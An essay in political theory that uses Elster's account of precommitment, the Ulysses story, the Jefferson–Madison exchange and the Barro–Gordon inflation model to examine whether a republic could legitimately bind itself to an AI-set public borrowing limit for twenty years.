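# Constitutional precommitment and democratic self-binding as a model for delegating decisions to AI

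## Binding oneself in advance, and what it would mean to bind a people to an AI

Precommitment, or self-binding, means acting now to make a choice one expects to want later impossible, harder or slower. Examples are a smoker who stops buying cigarettes and a saver who puts her money where she cannot reach it for a year. Political theorists have long applied the idea to constitutions. Most constitutions are entrenched, meaning that they are harder to change than ordinary laws, often because a change requires a supermajority, such as two thirds of the votes. Some theorists hold that a people which adopts such a rule binds itself. *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks* (1994), by the philosopher Jon Elster, opens with a line to that effect from the nineteenth-century American senator John Potter Stockton: constitutions are "chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments".

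If that is right, a people might also bind itself to the decisions of an AI for the same reason, to guard against its own later impulses. The argument extends self-binding from one man to a people, and then from a text to a machine, and it could fail at either step.

### Ulysses and his crew

The usual model for binding oneself in advance is an episode in book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She advises him to plug his men's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have them tie him to the mast and add more rope if he begs for release. Ulysses explains the plan to his crew and seals their ears, and they tie him up. When he hears the song, he wants to stay and signals for release, but two of the men tie him tighter while the others row on. They untie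 him once the ship is out of earshot.

The whole later debate depends on the parts of this story. An earlier self knows what is coming and makes a plan, and a later self hears the song and wants something else. The ropes hold regardless of what the later self wants. The crew tie the knots, refuse to loosen them, and finally undo them. The earlier self has ordered the crew to disregard the later self when he countermands that order.

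Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks a good question: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? In Homer they hardly need to work it out, because Ulysses predicts his second order when he gives the first, and cancels it in advance. That first order, more than the wax, keeps the men from untying him. The wax keeps out the song, but they can still see him signalling and understand him well enough to reach for more rope.

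In Homer's version, Ulysses never tells the crew when to release him. The political philosopher János Kis adds this instruction when he retells the story in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), where Ulysses forbids his release until the ship has left the island behind. The crew then have nothing to decide, so Kis can describe them as "mere means of his rational will". Anyone who authorises another agent to tie and untie him puts his control over his own actions at risk, but Kis thinks the precision of Ulysses' order removes that risk and so preserves his autonomy. A crew that had to guess when to release him would probably guess well on a short passage past an island, but a people that bound itself for decades could not safely rely on such a guess.

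### Elster's definition

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979, revised 1984), Elster developed the story into a theory of what he called imperfect rationality, the predicament of "being weak and knowing it". Ulysses was too weak to resist the Sirens without ropes, but rational enough to foresee this and have himself tied up.

Elster offered no one-sentence definition. He laid down five conditions that any definition must meet, which Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutional precommitment, sets out together. With t1 for the earlier time and t2 for the later, they are these:

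1. To bind oneself is to carry out a decision at t1 "in order to increase the probability" of carrying out some further decision at t2.
2. Where the act at t1 changes the set of options available at t2, it does not count as binding if the new set includes the old one.
3. Carrying out the decision at t1 must "set up some causal process in the external world".
4. The resistance to carrying out the decision at t1 must be smaller than the resistance the decision at t2 would have met had the earlier one not intervened.
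5. The binding must be "an act of commission, not of omission".

The words "in order to" make motive part of the definition. A smoker who refuses to buy another packet has bound herself, but one who leaves her cigarettes at home by accident has not, even if she smokes less that day. The definition also requires an external causal process, which rules out bare resolutions, or what Elster called "decisions to decide". Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, objects to this with the example of a modern Ulysses who walks home past a bar called the Sirens. For Elster, this man must do something to bind himself, such as take another street. Verbeek replies that the decision to go home can itself matter, because it settles a plan that gives him a reason to walk past. That may be true for one man on one evening, but a parliament that merely resolves to borrow less next year has not precommitted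 itself in Elster's sense. Parliaments often break such resolutions, which helps explain why he wanted a stricter requirement.

The condition on resistance requires that binding oneself be easier than resisting the temptation unbound, since otherwise there would be no point in the binding. Elster gives the least explanation for the condition that an omission cannot count as binding oneself, but it has some consequences in politics. He argued that a person's preference for staying in a state is no evidence that they would freely have entered it. So a people that goes on living under an old rule has not bound itself merely by failing to repeal it.

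F is the set of options open at t2 without the earlier act, and F′ is the set open after it. Elster's condition excludes every case in which F ⊆ F′, meaning that no option is lost. Verbeek restates the condition more strictly, requiring F′ to be a proper subset of F, so that some options are lost and none are gained. Elster's wording also allows acts that close some options and open others. It fits political rules better, since a rule that stops a government from doing one thing may well enable it to do another.

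It also matters what counts as an option. Elster's example is a man who tells his friends that he is giving up smoking. He can still smoke, but no longer "without any sarcastic comments", and Elster counts that as a change in the feasible set. On this reading, an option includes the burdens attached to it, so adding a burden removes the option of acting without it. A law that only a two-thirds vote can repeal therefore passes the test, because repeal remains possible but a bare majority can no longer achieve it.

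A later essay, Elster's *Ulises revisitado*, describes two very different ways of binding oneself. At a clinic in Denver, patients addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing to their drug use, leave it with the staff, and submit to random tests. If a test found cocaine, the clinic posted the letter. One doctor had addressed his to the state medical board. This device works by attaching a penalty to drug use. In the other case, a woman on low pay who was invited to a party where there would be crack gave a friend the money she needed for the coming week and told her not to hand it back before Monday, however hard she begged. Her instruction is almost the same as Ulysses' order to his crew, but with a release date.

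### From a king to an electorate

The earliest political use of the story that Elster knew of is in *Political Treatise*, by the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Spinoza wanted to show that a king's subjects could owe him absolute obedience and yet live under laws that he had no power to repeal. His solution was to treat the fundamental laws as the king's "eternal decrees". All law is then the king's declared will, though he can will things that are not law. Ministers who refuse an order that breaks the fundamental laws are still obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied. Spinoza says that kings commonly tell their judges to do justice even against the king's own command, because kings are men and the Sirens' song often captivates them.

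Spinoza's comparison of a king to Ulysses works easily because each is one man. The king who issues a decree and the king who later wants to break it are the same person, or at least hold the same office. An electorate is made up of many people, and its membership changes over time.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster argued that a direct democracy would be "incontinent, vacillating and inefficient". He counted as direct any system in which voters could recall their representatives at any time. Periodic elections take that power away between polling days, so he tentatively suggested that they could be interpreted as a device by which voters tie their own hands, the electorate "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". He also took up the economist Assar Lindbeck's suggestion of holding elections at random intervals. Politicians on a fixed timetable tend to put unpopular measures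 early in the term and popular ones late. Random timing would prevent this, so elections would bind politicians as well as voters.

His other example was the independent central bank, which sets interest rates without taking orders from ministers. The economist John Kay has applied the story of Ulysses to Britain, with the chancellor of the exchequer as Ulysses and the Bank of England's monetary policy committee as the crew, deaf to the Sirens.

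Elster later called his claim about elections a mistake, since no electorate had ever done anything of the kind. *Ulises revisitado* separates three questions about self-binding: whether an existing rule restrains people to good effect, whoever made it and why; whether its makers adopted it to restrain themselves; and whether a new restraint would be desirable. Elster's retraction about elections concerns the second question. A proposal to bind a people to an AI raises the third, so it needs its own argument regardless of the history of elections.

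### Advice, delegation and binding

People use "letting AI decide" to describe quite different arrangements. If a finance ministry asks an AI how much the state should borrow next year but leaves the choice to parliament, the AI is only giving advice. Parliament still has every option it had before and may be better informed.

If the AI's figure takes effect automatically but parliament can replace it on any day by an ordinary vote, parliament has delegated the decision, meaning that it has given another agent the authority to decide on its behalf. Delegation may save time, and it may produce better figures. But it offers almost no protection against temptation, because a parliament that is tempted can take the power back.

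Delegation is precommitment only when those who delegated a power cannot take it back at will. If parliament must win a supermajority, wait a long time, or both, before it can recover the power to set the borrowing figure, it can no longer decide by a simple majority to borrow more next week.

Some arrangements bind only partly. Norway's constitution, as Elster reported in 1994, let the government instruct the central bank but required it to make the instruction public. The government could still use its power, but not quietly, much like a man whose friends know he has given up smoking. If parliament could overrule an AI only by a recorded vote after a public debate, that rule would bind parliament about as weakly.

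If an AI forecasts tax receipts better than any ministry, a government has good reason to consult it, and perhaps to use its forecasts by default. But its skill alone does not justify making it hard to overrule. The people must also have grounds to doubt that they would use the power to overrule it well. Even then, a written rule or a committee of economists might work as well as an AI.

### The borrowing limit

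In an invented example, a republic votes, by 51 per cent to 49, to let an AI set the limit on public borrowing each year for the next 20 years. Parliament still decides taxes and spending, but the government may not borrow more than the limit. The arrangement can end early only if two thirds of one parliament vote to end it and two thirds of the next parliament, after an election, do the same. A little over a third of the members in either parliament can therefore keep it in force.

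The AI is the only unusual part of an arrangement that a people can enter by a bare majority but leave only by a two-thirds vote. Elster names supermajorities and delays as the most important instruments of constitutional precommitment. Sweden requires two successive parliaments to pass a constitutional amendment, and Norway combines a delay with a supermajority. The unequal thresholds also have plenty of precedent, because constitutions that require a supermajority for amendment have usually come into force by simple majority.

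The vote meets Elster's conditions reasonably well. It is a deliberate act, it removes the option of raising the limit by simple majority, and it sets up something outside the later parliament's immediate control. But it may not meet the condition about motive. Elster points out that politicians may give up control of a central bank just to shift the blame when something goes wrong. If the republic's leaders backed the AI for that reason, the law would not be an act of self-binding on their part, even with identical wording.

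The case comes in three versions, which differ in how much the AI decides.

In the first version, the AI applies a fixed formula. The law might set the limit at 2 per cent of national income, plus a stated amount for each point of unemployment above some level. The AI collects the data and calculates the limit, which a spreadsheet might do instead. This is as close as any machine could come to the role of Ulysses' crew.

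In version two the law sets a goal, such as keeping the public debt from outgrowing the economy over the 20 years, and the AI uses its own judgment to set each year's figure. Elster explains why a government might prefer this when he discusses monetary policy. A simple mechanical rule cannot adjust to unforeseen events, and a rule that specified the best response to every contingency would be impossibly complex. Governments that accept this reasoning give the discretion to an independent central bank, and some countries (Germany is his example) write price stability into the constitution as the bank's goal.

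In version three, the AI has authority over the whole budget, including taxes and spending. Neither of Elster's examples goes this far. Voters between elections still have representatives they chose, and a central bank has one task. Ulysses gave up a single choice for a single passage, then took back command of the ship.

Each part of the case raises a question. Why would the republic expect its later parliaments to borrow badly, and does it know this as surely as Ulysses knew about the Sirens? Could the limit let the republic do something it now cannot, such as make promises that lenders believe? Have the 51 per cent bound themselves, or have they bound the other 49 and the children who will be voting in year 15? What happens if a parliament ignores the figure? When the AI pursues an aim instead of applying a formula, is it still carrying out an order? If a war or a banking collapse comes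 in year six, who may break the arrangement, and who decides that the emergency is real? Would the people still govern themselves, in the sense of ruling those who decide for them and treating one another as equals in doing so? Once these questions are answered, how much support does the comparison with Ulysses still give the arrangement?

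## Why a people might distrust its own future choices

A republic would hand its borrowing limit to an AI only if its current voters expected later parliaments to borrow in ways those voters consider bad. Elster identifies three reasons why people might expect to depart from their own plans: they may act on passion, they may grow more impatient as the moment of choice approaches, or they may need others to believe a promise that they will later benefit from breaking.

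Elster calls the second and third reasons time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but the planner will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The three reasons differ in how well they carry over from one person to a whole people, and they call for different remedies.

### Peter sober and Peter drunk

In Stockton's remark about chains, men put them on while sane so that they will not die by their own hand on the day they go mad. Elster takes a more everyday example from the political theorist Stephen Holmes, in which Peter when sober ties the hands of Peter when drunk. Sober Peter has the better claim to be obeyed because he sees more clearly, and Peter will probably agree by the next morning. This difference between an earlier self who thinks clearly and a later self whose judgment is impaired is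 a cognitive asymmetry.

In one of the Tanner Lectures, the economist Thomas Schelling claimed only that people act as if two selves took turns in command, and declined to say whether a person really contains two. Someone who puts the alarm clock across the room, for example, is managing himself much as he might manage somebody else.

Elster uses "passion" broadly, for drunkenness and craving as well as anger, fear and greed, and he describes three ways it upsets a plan. It can distort beliefs, as when a man who meant to take a taxi home from a party gets drunk and becomes convinced he is fit to drive. It can drive out every other consideration, so that someone who has resolved to keep calm in an unpleasant meeting loses his temper when provoked. Or the person may give in while knowing he should not, like a smoker trying to stop who accepts a cigarette at a party. A large enough penalty may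 still deter the driver and the smoker, but not the person in the meeting, who has stopped thinking about consequences and needs something that makes the act impossible.

Delegates to the constitutional conventions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 often spoke of containing the passions of majorities, and one of their main remedies was delay. Supporters of a second chamber argued that it would slow legislation and let tempers cool. Most of the Paris deputies thought the king's power to suspend a law would do the same. The American presidential veto had a different purpose. Gouverneur Morris, a delegate at Philadelphia, wanted it to check measures such as printing paper money and cancelling debts, which debtors would want next year as much as this year. Delay doesn't help against a lasting interest, so Congress needs a supermajority to override a veto.

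Lasting passions raise a further difficulty, because the people who most need the restraint will not vote for it. Elster's example is Bulgaria, where the constitution-makers of 1991 shared the public's strong hostility toward Turks and gave minorities the weakest protection in any of Eastern Europe's new constitutions.

Public borrowing doesn't fit the picture of drunk Peter well, because a budget usually takes months to prepare and nobody drafts one in a rage. A war scare or a run on the banks might bring on something like drunkenness, but heavy borrowing may be right at such times, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether it is sensible or panicked. A republic is also never simply sober or drunk. Some citizens are calm while others are furious, and each camp tends to think that it is the sober one. If passion were the only worry, a second vote after three months would deal with most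 of it, and the people would give up far less control than if they handed over the power for 20 years. Elster himself later ranked passion as the least important reason for constitutional precommitment, though the most important for precommitment by individuals.

People often confuse this complaint with a different one about voters. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that democratic decisions suffer from ignorance, irrationality and short-termism. Learning about politics takes a voter much effort and gains her almost nothing, since her one vote rarely matters, so most voters stay ignorant. For similar reasons, they do not think carefully about what they do know. Porter and Gibbons conclude only that it is doubtful that democracy always minimises the risk of human extinction and comparable disasters, so there is reason to permit experiments with other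 systems.

But these conditions are always present. If voters are ignorant about debt in year six, they were probably just as ignorant on the day they voted for the AI. A Peter who is always drunk has no sober moment in which to bind himself. The conditions Porter and Gibbons describe could at most support an epistemic asymmetry, in which one decision procedure is more likely than another to reach correct decisions, whatever anyone's state of mind. That might be a reason to prefer experts or machines to voters, but it is a different reason from the one Ulysses had for binding himself.

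### Impatience that grows as the date approaches

People usually value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, which economists call discounting. Orthodox economists assume that it is exponential: a reward t days away is worth its full value multiplied by rᵗ, where r is a fixed number below 1. Behavioural psychologists hold that it is hyperbolic:

value = reward / (1 + kt)

Here k is a positive constant, and a higher k means more impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day and someone must choose between a reward of 60 on day 10 and a reward of 100 on day 12.

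| Seen from | 60 on day 10 | 100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Day 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Day 10 | 60 | 33 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the 100. On day 8 she values the two equally, and on day 10 she takes the 60. She has learned nothing new, and the rewards have not changed. Her preference changes because, under the formula, two extra days reduce a reward's value much less when added to a ten-day wait than when the alternative is to have something now.

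This reversal cannot happen with exponential discounting. Waiting is better if 100 × r² is more than 60, so r must be above about 0.77, whichever day she makes the comparison. So only the hyperbolic discounter has a reason to bind herself, and she must do it before day 8. By Elster's reckoning, she should give up no more for the binding than the difference between the two rewards as she values them at the time, which is about 2.2 on day 0.

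An exponential discounter with a low r prefers the 60 from the start. She may be unwise, but she has no later change of mind to guard against. Likewise, if voters care little about what happens in 30 years and always will, they have no reason of their own to adopt a borrowing limit, even if their grandchildren might have a good reason to want one. Porter and Gibbons point out that politicians seeking re-election favour visible benefits now, because the later generations who will bear the costs cannot vote them out. That is a conflict between two groups of people, and it gives the earlier group no motive to bind itself.

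Elster thinks smokers and gamblers are poor evidence for hyperbolic discounting, because craving might explain their lapses just as well. He prefers cases without craving, such as failing to save, exercise or get up early. His *Coda* (2000), the closing chapter of a later book on precommitment, classes this sort of delay as a temptation in its own right and quotes St Augustine's prayer: "Give me chastity and continence, but not yet." American banks used to offer a remedy for failing to save, called Christmas clubs. Members paid in every week, in person, for little or no interest, and could not take their money out until late November. The clubs were a terrible investment, but people joined because they could not get at the money.

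Recent experimental work suggests that people favor the present more strongly when the consequences of a choice are certain. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide tasks taking about thirty to fifty minutes between two weeks. He compared the choices they made two days before the workday with those they made when the work was imminent, and found far more present bias when the consequence of the choice was certain. Public borrowing is somewhat similar, since the money arrives immediately and with certainty, while the cost is spread over many years and depends on growth and interest rates. But a parliament is very different from a worker putting off a task, and the evidence on individuals is mixed. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, note that many people look perfectly consistent when making very simple choices in a laboratory.

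Elster applies the idea to the proposal for a balanced-budget amendment to the American constitution. He suspects that the main argument for it is that Congress cannot resist lobbyists, but he thinks it conceivable that members of Congress also procrastinate. They agree that the budget ought to balance in the future, but when that time comes they put it off again. His remedy has two delays. The first, between proposing a constitutional change and adopting it, protects the amendment from sudden repeal once it is in force. The second, between adopting the amendment and applying it, may be the only way to get it passed, since members will accept limits on a later Congress that they would refuse for their own. By the same logic, the republic could vote now for a borrowing limit that starts in five years. Elster says he knows of no case in which anyone has cited hyperbolic discounting as a reason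 for a constitutional rule.

### How consistent citizens can make an inconsistent group

A people may be time-inconsistent even if none of its members is. Suppose a state has two citizens who discount exponentially, one with a yearly factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5, and it gives their interests equal weight. On average, a benefit counts for 1 if it comes now, 0.7 if it comes next year and 0.53 if it comes the year after (the mean of 0.81 and 0.25).

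The state in this example multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.7 if it is one year away and by 0.53 if it is two years away. Offered 1 unit now or 1.4 units in a year, it takes the 1 unit, because 1.4 × 0.7 is 0.98. Offered 1 unit in a year or 1.4 units in two years, it plans to wait for the 1.4, because 1.4 × 0.53 is 0.74, which is more than 0.7. A year later, it faces the first choice again and takes the 1 unit.

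Neither citizen has changed her mind about whether to wait. But the impatient citizen cares so little about distant benefits that plans for distant years mostly follow the patient citizen's wishes. Once the money is available, the impatient citizen cares about it as much as anyone, and her wishes count fully.

Jackson and Yariv (2015) prove a much more general result in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. If people differ at all in their time preferences, any method of combining those preferences is time-inconsistent, unless it follows a single person's wishes or sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. In an earlier draft, they also show that if a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic formula with k equal to 1. A group of exponential discounters can therefore behave collectively like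 one person who keeps planning to save and then putting it off.

In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked subjects to act as "social planners", choosing for other participants who discounted the future at different rates. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, and fewer than two per cent were time-consistent. This suggests that people who try to be fair to others with different time preferences will make present-biased choices without being told to. It does not show that parliaments will do the same, since they decide by counting votes rather than by adding up other people's interests.

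If the state put the choice between 1 and 1.4 to a majority vote, each citizen would vote the same way at every date, so the majority would never reverse itself. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting over richer choices, such as rival spending plans for several years, can produce cycles in which plan A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A parliament in such a cycle might well drop this year's plan next year, though impatience would not be the cause. Elster cites a proof that, under fairly weak assumptions about people's preferences, requiring a 64 per cent majority prevents these cycles, but perhaps no proposal will pass at that level. He considers this a very serious problem for a yearly budget, which has no existing arrangement to fall back on. A borrowing limit issued by an AI every year would provide a fallback, but so would a rule that last year's limit carries over.

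Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition requires more than consistency. It also requires the group to rank future options in the same way at whatever date it judges them, which in the example means giving the two citizens equal weight every year. If that requirement is dropped, a group can be consistent without a dictator, but it must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year. After one year the patient citizen has 64 per cent of the total weight and the impatient one 36 per cent. The average discount factor applied to next year's benefit is then about 0.76, so waiting is worth 1.06 and the state keeps to its plan.

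The objection is formally right, and Millner and Heal give a case in which the shift in weights looks fair. Identical twins, one impatient and one patient, inherit a fortune at 60. A planner who divides it equally and then leaves them alone is consistent, and the impatient twin cannot complain ten years later if she has spent her share faster. A planner who came back and weighed the sisters equally again would have reason to take money from the patient twin.

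A republic cannot divide its borrowing into private shares, though, which makes the shift in weights look much worse. By year ten the patient citizen in the example has over 99 per cent of the weight. A people that gives its members equal weight at every election cannot accept that, and Millner and Heal concede that constant weights may describe decisions across generations more plausibly. An AI that held such a people to its original plan for 20 years would prevent the reversals by deciding later questions almost entirely as the most patient citizens wished.

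### Promises that it will pay to break

Elster's third reason can apply even when everyone involved is patient and clear-headed. In one of his examples, a firm wants its workers to know that it would lay off the newest first. Workers who believed this would stay longer and so be more productive. But a firm in trouble will want to dismiss its least productive workers, whatever it promised. Workers know this and leave more readily, which makes trouble more likely. The firm may do better to encourage a trade union that can hold it to the promise, even though the union will also ask for higher wages.

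Governments are in this position when they promise low inflation. Kydland and Prescott (1977) first set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The economics Nobel committee (2004) credited them with the key insight that many policy decisions, on taxes as well as money, suffer from time inconsistency. Robert Barro and David Gordon built a compact model of the problem in 1983.

Workers and employers first agree on wages, with some rate of inflation in mind. The government then chooses the actual rate. If inflation turns out higher than they expected, real wages fall, firms hire more people and output rises. In a common version of the model the government wants to minimise this loss:

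L = ½[π² + λ(a(π − πᵉ) − k)²]

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a is how much output rises for each point of unexpected inflation, and λ is the weight the government puts on output relative to inflation. The letter k now stands for how far above its normal level the government wants output to be.

When the government chooses π, it can no longer change πᵉ, because the wage agreements are already in force. It raises inflation until the gain from a little more output equals the harm from a little more inflation:

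π + λa(a(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

But people can work this out too, and they will expect whatever rate the government is going to choose. Putting π = πᵉ removes the middle term and leaves

π = λak

If λ is 0.5, a is 1 and k is 4 per cent, inflation is 2 per cent. Because everyone expects it, output does not rise.

A promise of zero inflation would fail for this reason. If people believed it, the government's best move would be to set inflation at 1.33 per cent and enjoy the extra output. If they expected 1.33 per cent, its best move would be 1.78 per cent. Once they expect 2 per cent, it has no reason to go higher. Under the formula, the government's loss is 2.67 if it fools everyone, 4 if it promises zero and keeps its word, and 6 if nobody believes it. It cannot fool people who understand its motives, so it ends up with a loss of 6 and would gain by giving up the power to choose.

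The argument does not require anyone to be drunk, weak-willed or badly informed, and Elster stresses that it holds even if the government cares only about the public interest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains why this is surprising. Complaints about government are easy to explain when a despot rules or citizens have conflicting goals, but Kydland and Prescott found a problem in a society of identical households.

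The model assumes that the government wants more output than the economy normally produces. If it is content with the normal level, k is zero and so is the bias. There may be good motives for wanting more (Elster mentions the belief that normal unemployment is too high), but a government that stopped trying to exceed the normal level would not need to bind itself.

### The conservative banker

As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and so has a lower λ. If the banker's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, inflation in the example falls from 2 to 0.4 per cent.

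The drawback is that the banker does less to offset economic shocks. Suppose that after workers and employers have fixed wages, an oil shock would by itself cut output by 3 per cent. A government with a λ of 0.5 would allow an extra point of inflation to limit the fall to 2 per cent. The banker allows only about a quarter of a point, and output falls by 2.7 per cent. Elster worries about a more extreme case, in which a board's principles prove disastrously rigid or the board cares more about its reputation among other central bankers than about the country. Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that a contract penalising the banker for inflation could in theory remove the bias without weakening the response to shocks.

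Freedom from ministers is not enough, because a banker with the same λ as the government would make the same choice, 2 per cent. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a paper in a 1990s Federal Reserve Bank of Boston volume, therefore measures independence by the weight the bank puts on inflation relative to output. The banker helps because her preferences differ from the government's, provided the government cannot take the decision back once wages are settled.

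The effect of central bank independence on inflation is less certain in practice than the theory suggests. *More Effective than We Thought* (Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, 2020) compares the legal independence of central banks with inflation across developing countries from 1980 to 2013. Inflation was lower where the law gave the bank more independence, and the link was stronger in more democratic countries. But countries do not adopt independent central banks at random. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a financial sector opposed to inflation may both protect the bank and keep prices down, in which case independence is more a result of that opposition than a cause of low inflation. To address this problem, Philipp Baumann, Michael Schomaker and Enzo Rossi (2021) used an explicit causal model of inflation to decide which other influences to adjust for, and did not find strong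 support for the claim that many years of independence necessarily lower inflation. Legal independence may also be a poor measure of how independent a bank is in practice. Halac and Yared (2020) use the Barro–Gordon framework to study how political factors affect a central bank's policy, and find effects on the path of inflation over time as well as on its average.

Events in the United States have shown how such pressure can fall on the people who run a central bank without any change to the law that makes it independent. In August 2025 President Donald Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denied. The courts kept her in office while they considered her challenge. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department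 had served the bank with grand jury subpoenas. He said the threat of prosecution was a consequence of the bank setting rates by its own assessment instead of the president's preferences.

### What follows for the borrowing limit

Debt can create the same problem as inflation. When the republic sells 20-year bonds, lenders set the interest rate according to how much they expect later parliaments to borrow. Further borrowing makes those loans riskier, but the rate on the old bonds stays the same. A later parliament therefore has a motive to borrow more than its predecessor would have liked, and lenders who foresee this demand a higher rate from the start. This could happen even if citizens were prudent and well informed, so the strategic reason is the least insulting to voters of the three. It also gives the best case for putting the limit out of parliament's reach.

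Procrastination also gives some support, mainly for deciding the limit early and applying it later. A fixed formula would be enough for that, whether or not an AI calculates it. The strategic reason can support a delegate with its own judgment, because a formula that lenders find credible may still serve the country badly after a shock. Elster holds that delays cannot help individuals with credibility problems. This seems too strong for a state, since a rule that takes five years to repeal should reassure someone lending for three years, though it would do little to reassure the buyer of a 20-year bond.

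If the republic's AI shared the public's values exactly and chose the best limit afresh each year, the model implies that it would give in to the same temptation as parliament just as often. This is awkward for people who propose to let an AI decide public questions, because they often want it to share the public's values. To help, the AI must either keep an earlier commitment when breaking it would look better, or weigh debt more heavily than the citizens do. In both cases, the republic would knowingly choose a delegate that will sometimes refuse what most citizens want, even though they may be right, by their own values, to want it that year.

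A committee of economists with long terms could play this part, as central bankers already do. An AI might have some advantages over them. The government in Rogoff's model has to find a person with the right temperament and hope that it lasts, whereas the makers of an AI might be able to set its priorities directly, if they know how to do so reliably. An AI also has no personal finances or career to protect, although the people who operate it do. But lenders would have to believe that the AI would behave as described for 20 years, and they have far more experience of judging central bankers.

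## How a constraint can give a people powers it would otherwise lack

If lenders trust a borrowing limit, the republic can borrow on terms that it could not get before. The limit is then an enabling constraint, a rule that gives those under it an ability they would otherwise lack. Stephen Holmes built a defence of constitutions on this idea. His *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) opens with the contrary view, in a line from Rousseau that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy* (Consani, 2015) points out that Holmes's account of constitutions differs from the pictures of both drunken Peter and Ulysses.

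### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Paine and Thomas Jefferson held that the dead may not bind the living. Edmund Burke had argued that the Parliament that put William and Mary on the English throne bound the nation to their line forever. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Paine replied that no parliament could have such a right, because every generation must be as free to act as the ones before it. He thought old laws still had force only because the living could repeal them and had not done so.

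Jefferson took a stricter view in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, where he argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take what it produces without owning it. He reasoned that a man who could charge his land with debts lasting beyond his own lifetime would use up the income of people not yet born. He concluded that no man has the right to do this, and that a generation has no more rights than its members.

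Jefferson then worked out how long a generation lasts. He imagined people who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. A real population changes daily, so he looked for a constant term, the time in which half the adults alive at the start of a debt would die. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and supposed a society with that many births every year and the same pattern of deaths. It would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

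Jefferson held that no debt, law or constitution could validly last longer than nineteen years, and that enforcing one after that would be "an act of force and not of right". Paine was satisfied with the power of repeal, but Jefferson was not, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often keep a majority from using it.

Yet Jefferson accepted constitutional limits in principle. He wanted France's new constitution to declare that neither the legislature nor the nation could contract more debt than it could repay in 19 years. Lenders would then be careful, and governments would find it harder to pay for wars. Rothwell observes that Jefferson seems to leave each generation free to bind itself. The invented republic's 20-year arrangement would exceed the 19-year limit, which Jefferson based on Buffon's mortality figures, by a year. Adults now live longer, so the same calculation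 would allow more time.

### Madison asks where majority rule comes from

James Madison replied in February 1790 with several practical objections (*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*). A constitution that lapsed every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age. Each renewal would stir up factions, and if they failed to agree there might be no government at all. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws. If those lapsed too, people would fight over whether to restore the old distribution of property or draw up a new one, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

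Madison pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as debts. A war to repel an invader benefits people not yet born, and may cost more than 19 years of taxes can repay. He thought it was enough for each generation to inherit at least as much benefit as debt.

Madison's most searching objection concerns majorities. Jefferson set the term at 19 years because half of the adults would have died by then, which assumes that a majority speaks for everyone. Madison thought majority rule came from an agreement among people, not from nature, and that until they agreed to it, only a unanimous decision could bind anyone. If only express consent counts, everyone who comes of age must expressly accept majority rule, or society must pass every law again unanimously. The only way Madison saw to avoid this was to rely on tacit assent, which he inferred wherever nobody positively dissents.

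It is reasonable to infer consent from the survival of a law that a bare majority could repeal, but the inference is much weaker for an entrenched law. In the republic, 60 per cent of parliament could vote every year to end the AI's authority and the arrangement would still stand, so its survival would be almost no evidence of consent. Paine's argument that leaving a law unrepealed amounts to consent fails there for the same reason.

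### A crowd has to have a procedure before it can decide

Holmes begins his argument with Madison's question. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, Holmes (2012) says that collective choice presupposes majority rule and therefore cannot have produced it.

Suppose 100 villagers are considering a bridge. Forty prefer a wooden bridge, then a stone one, then no bridge. Thirty-five prefer stone, then no bridge, then wood. The other 25 want no bridge, but would take stone over wood. If the most popular first choice wins, the village builds in wood. If the top two go to a run-off, stone wins by 60 to 40. If any spending needs unanimous support, there is no bridge. The villagers' preferences are the same in each case, and they can't make a decision as a village until they have a rule for deciding.

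For Holmes, the main flaw in the comparison with Ulysses is that Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew when he ordered them to tie him to the mast. A scattered population with no decision rule cannot give an order, and may not even know who belongs to it. On this view, a people cannot bind itself by founding a constitution, because before the founding there is no people that could act.

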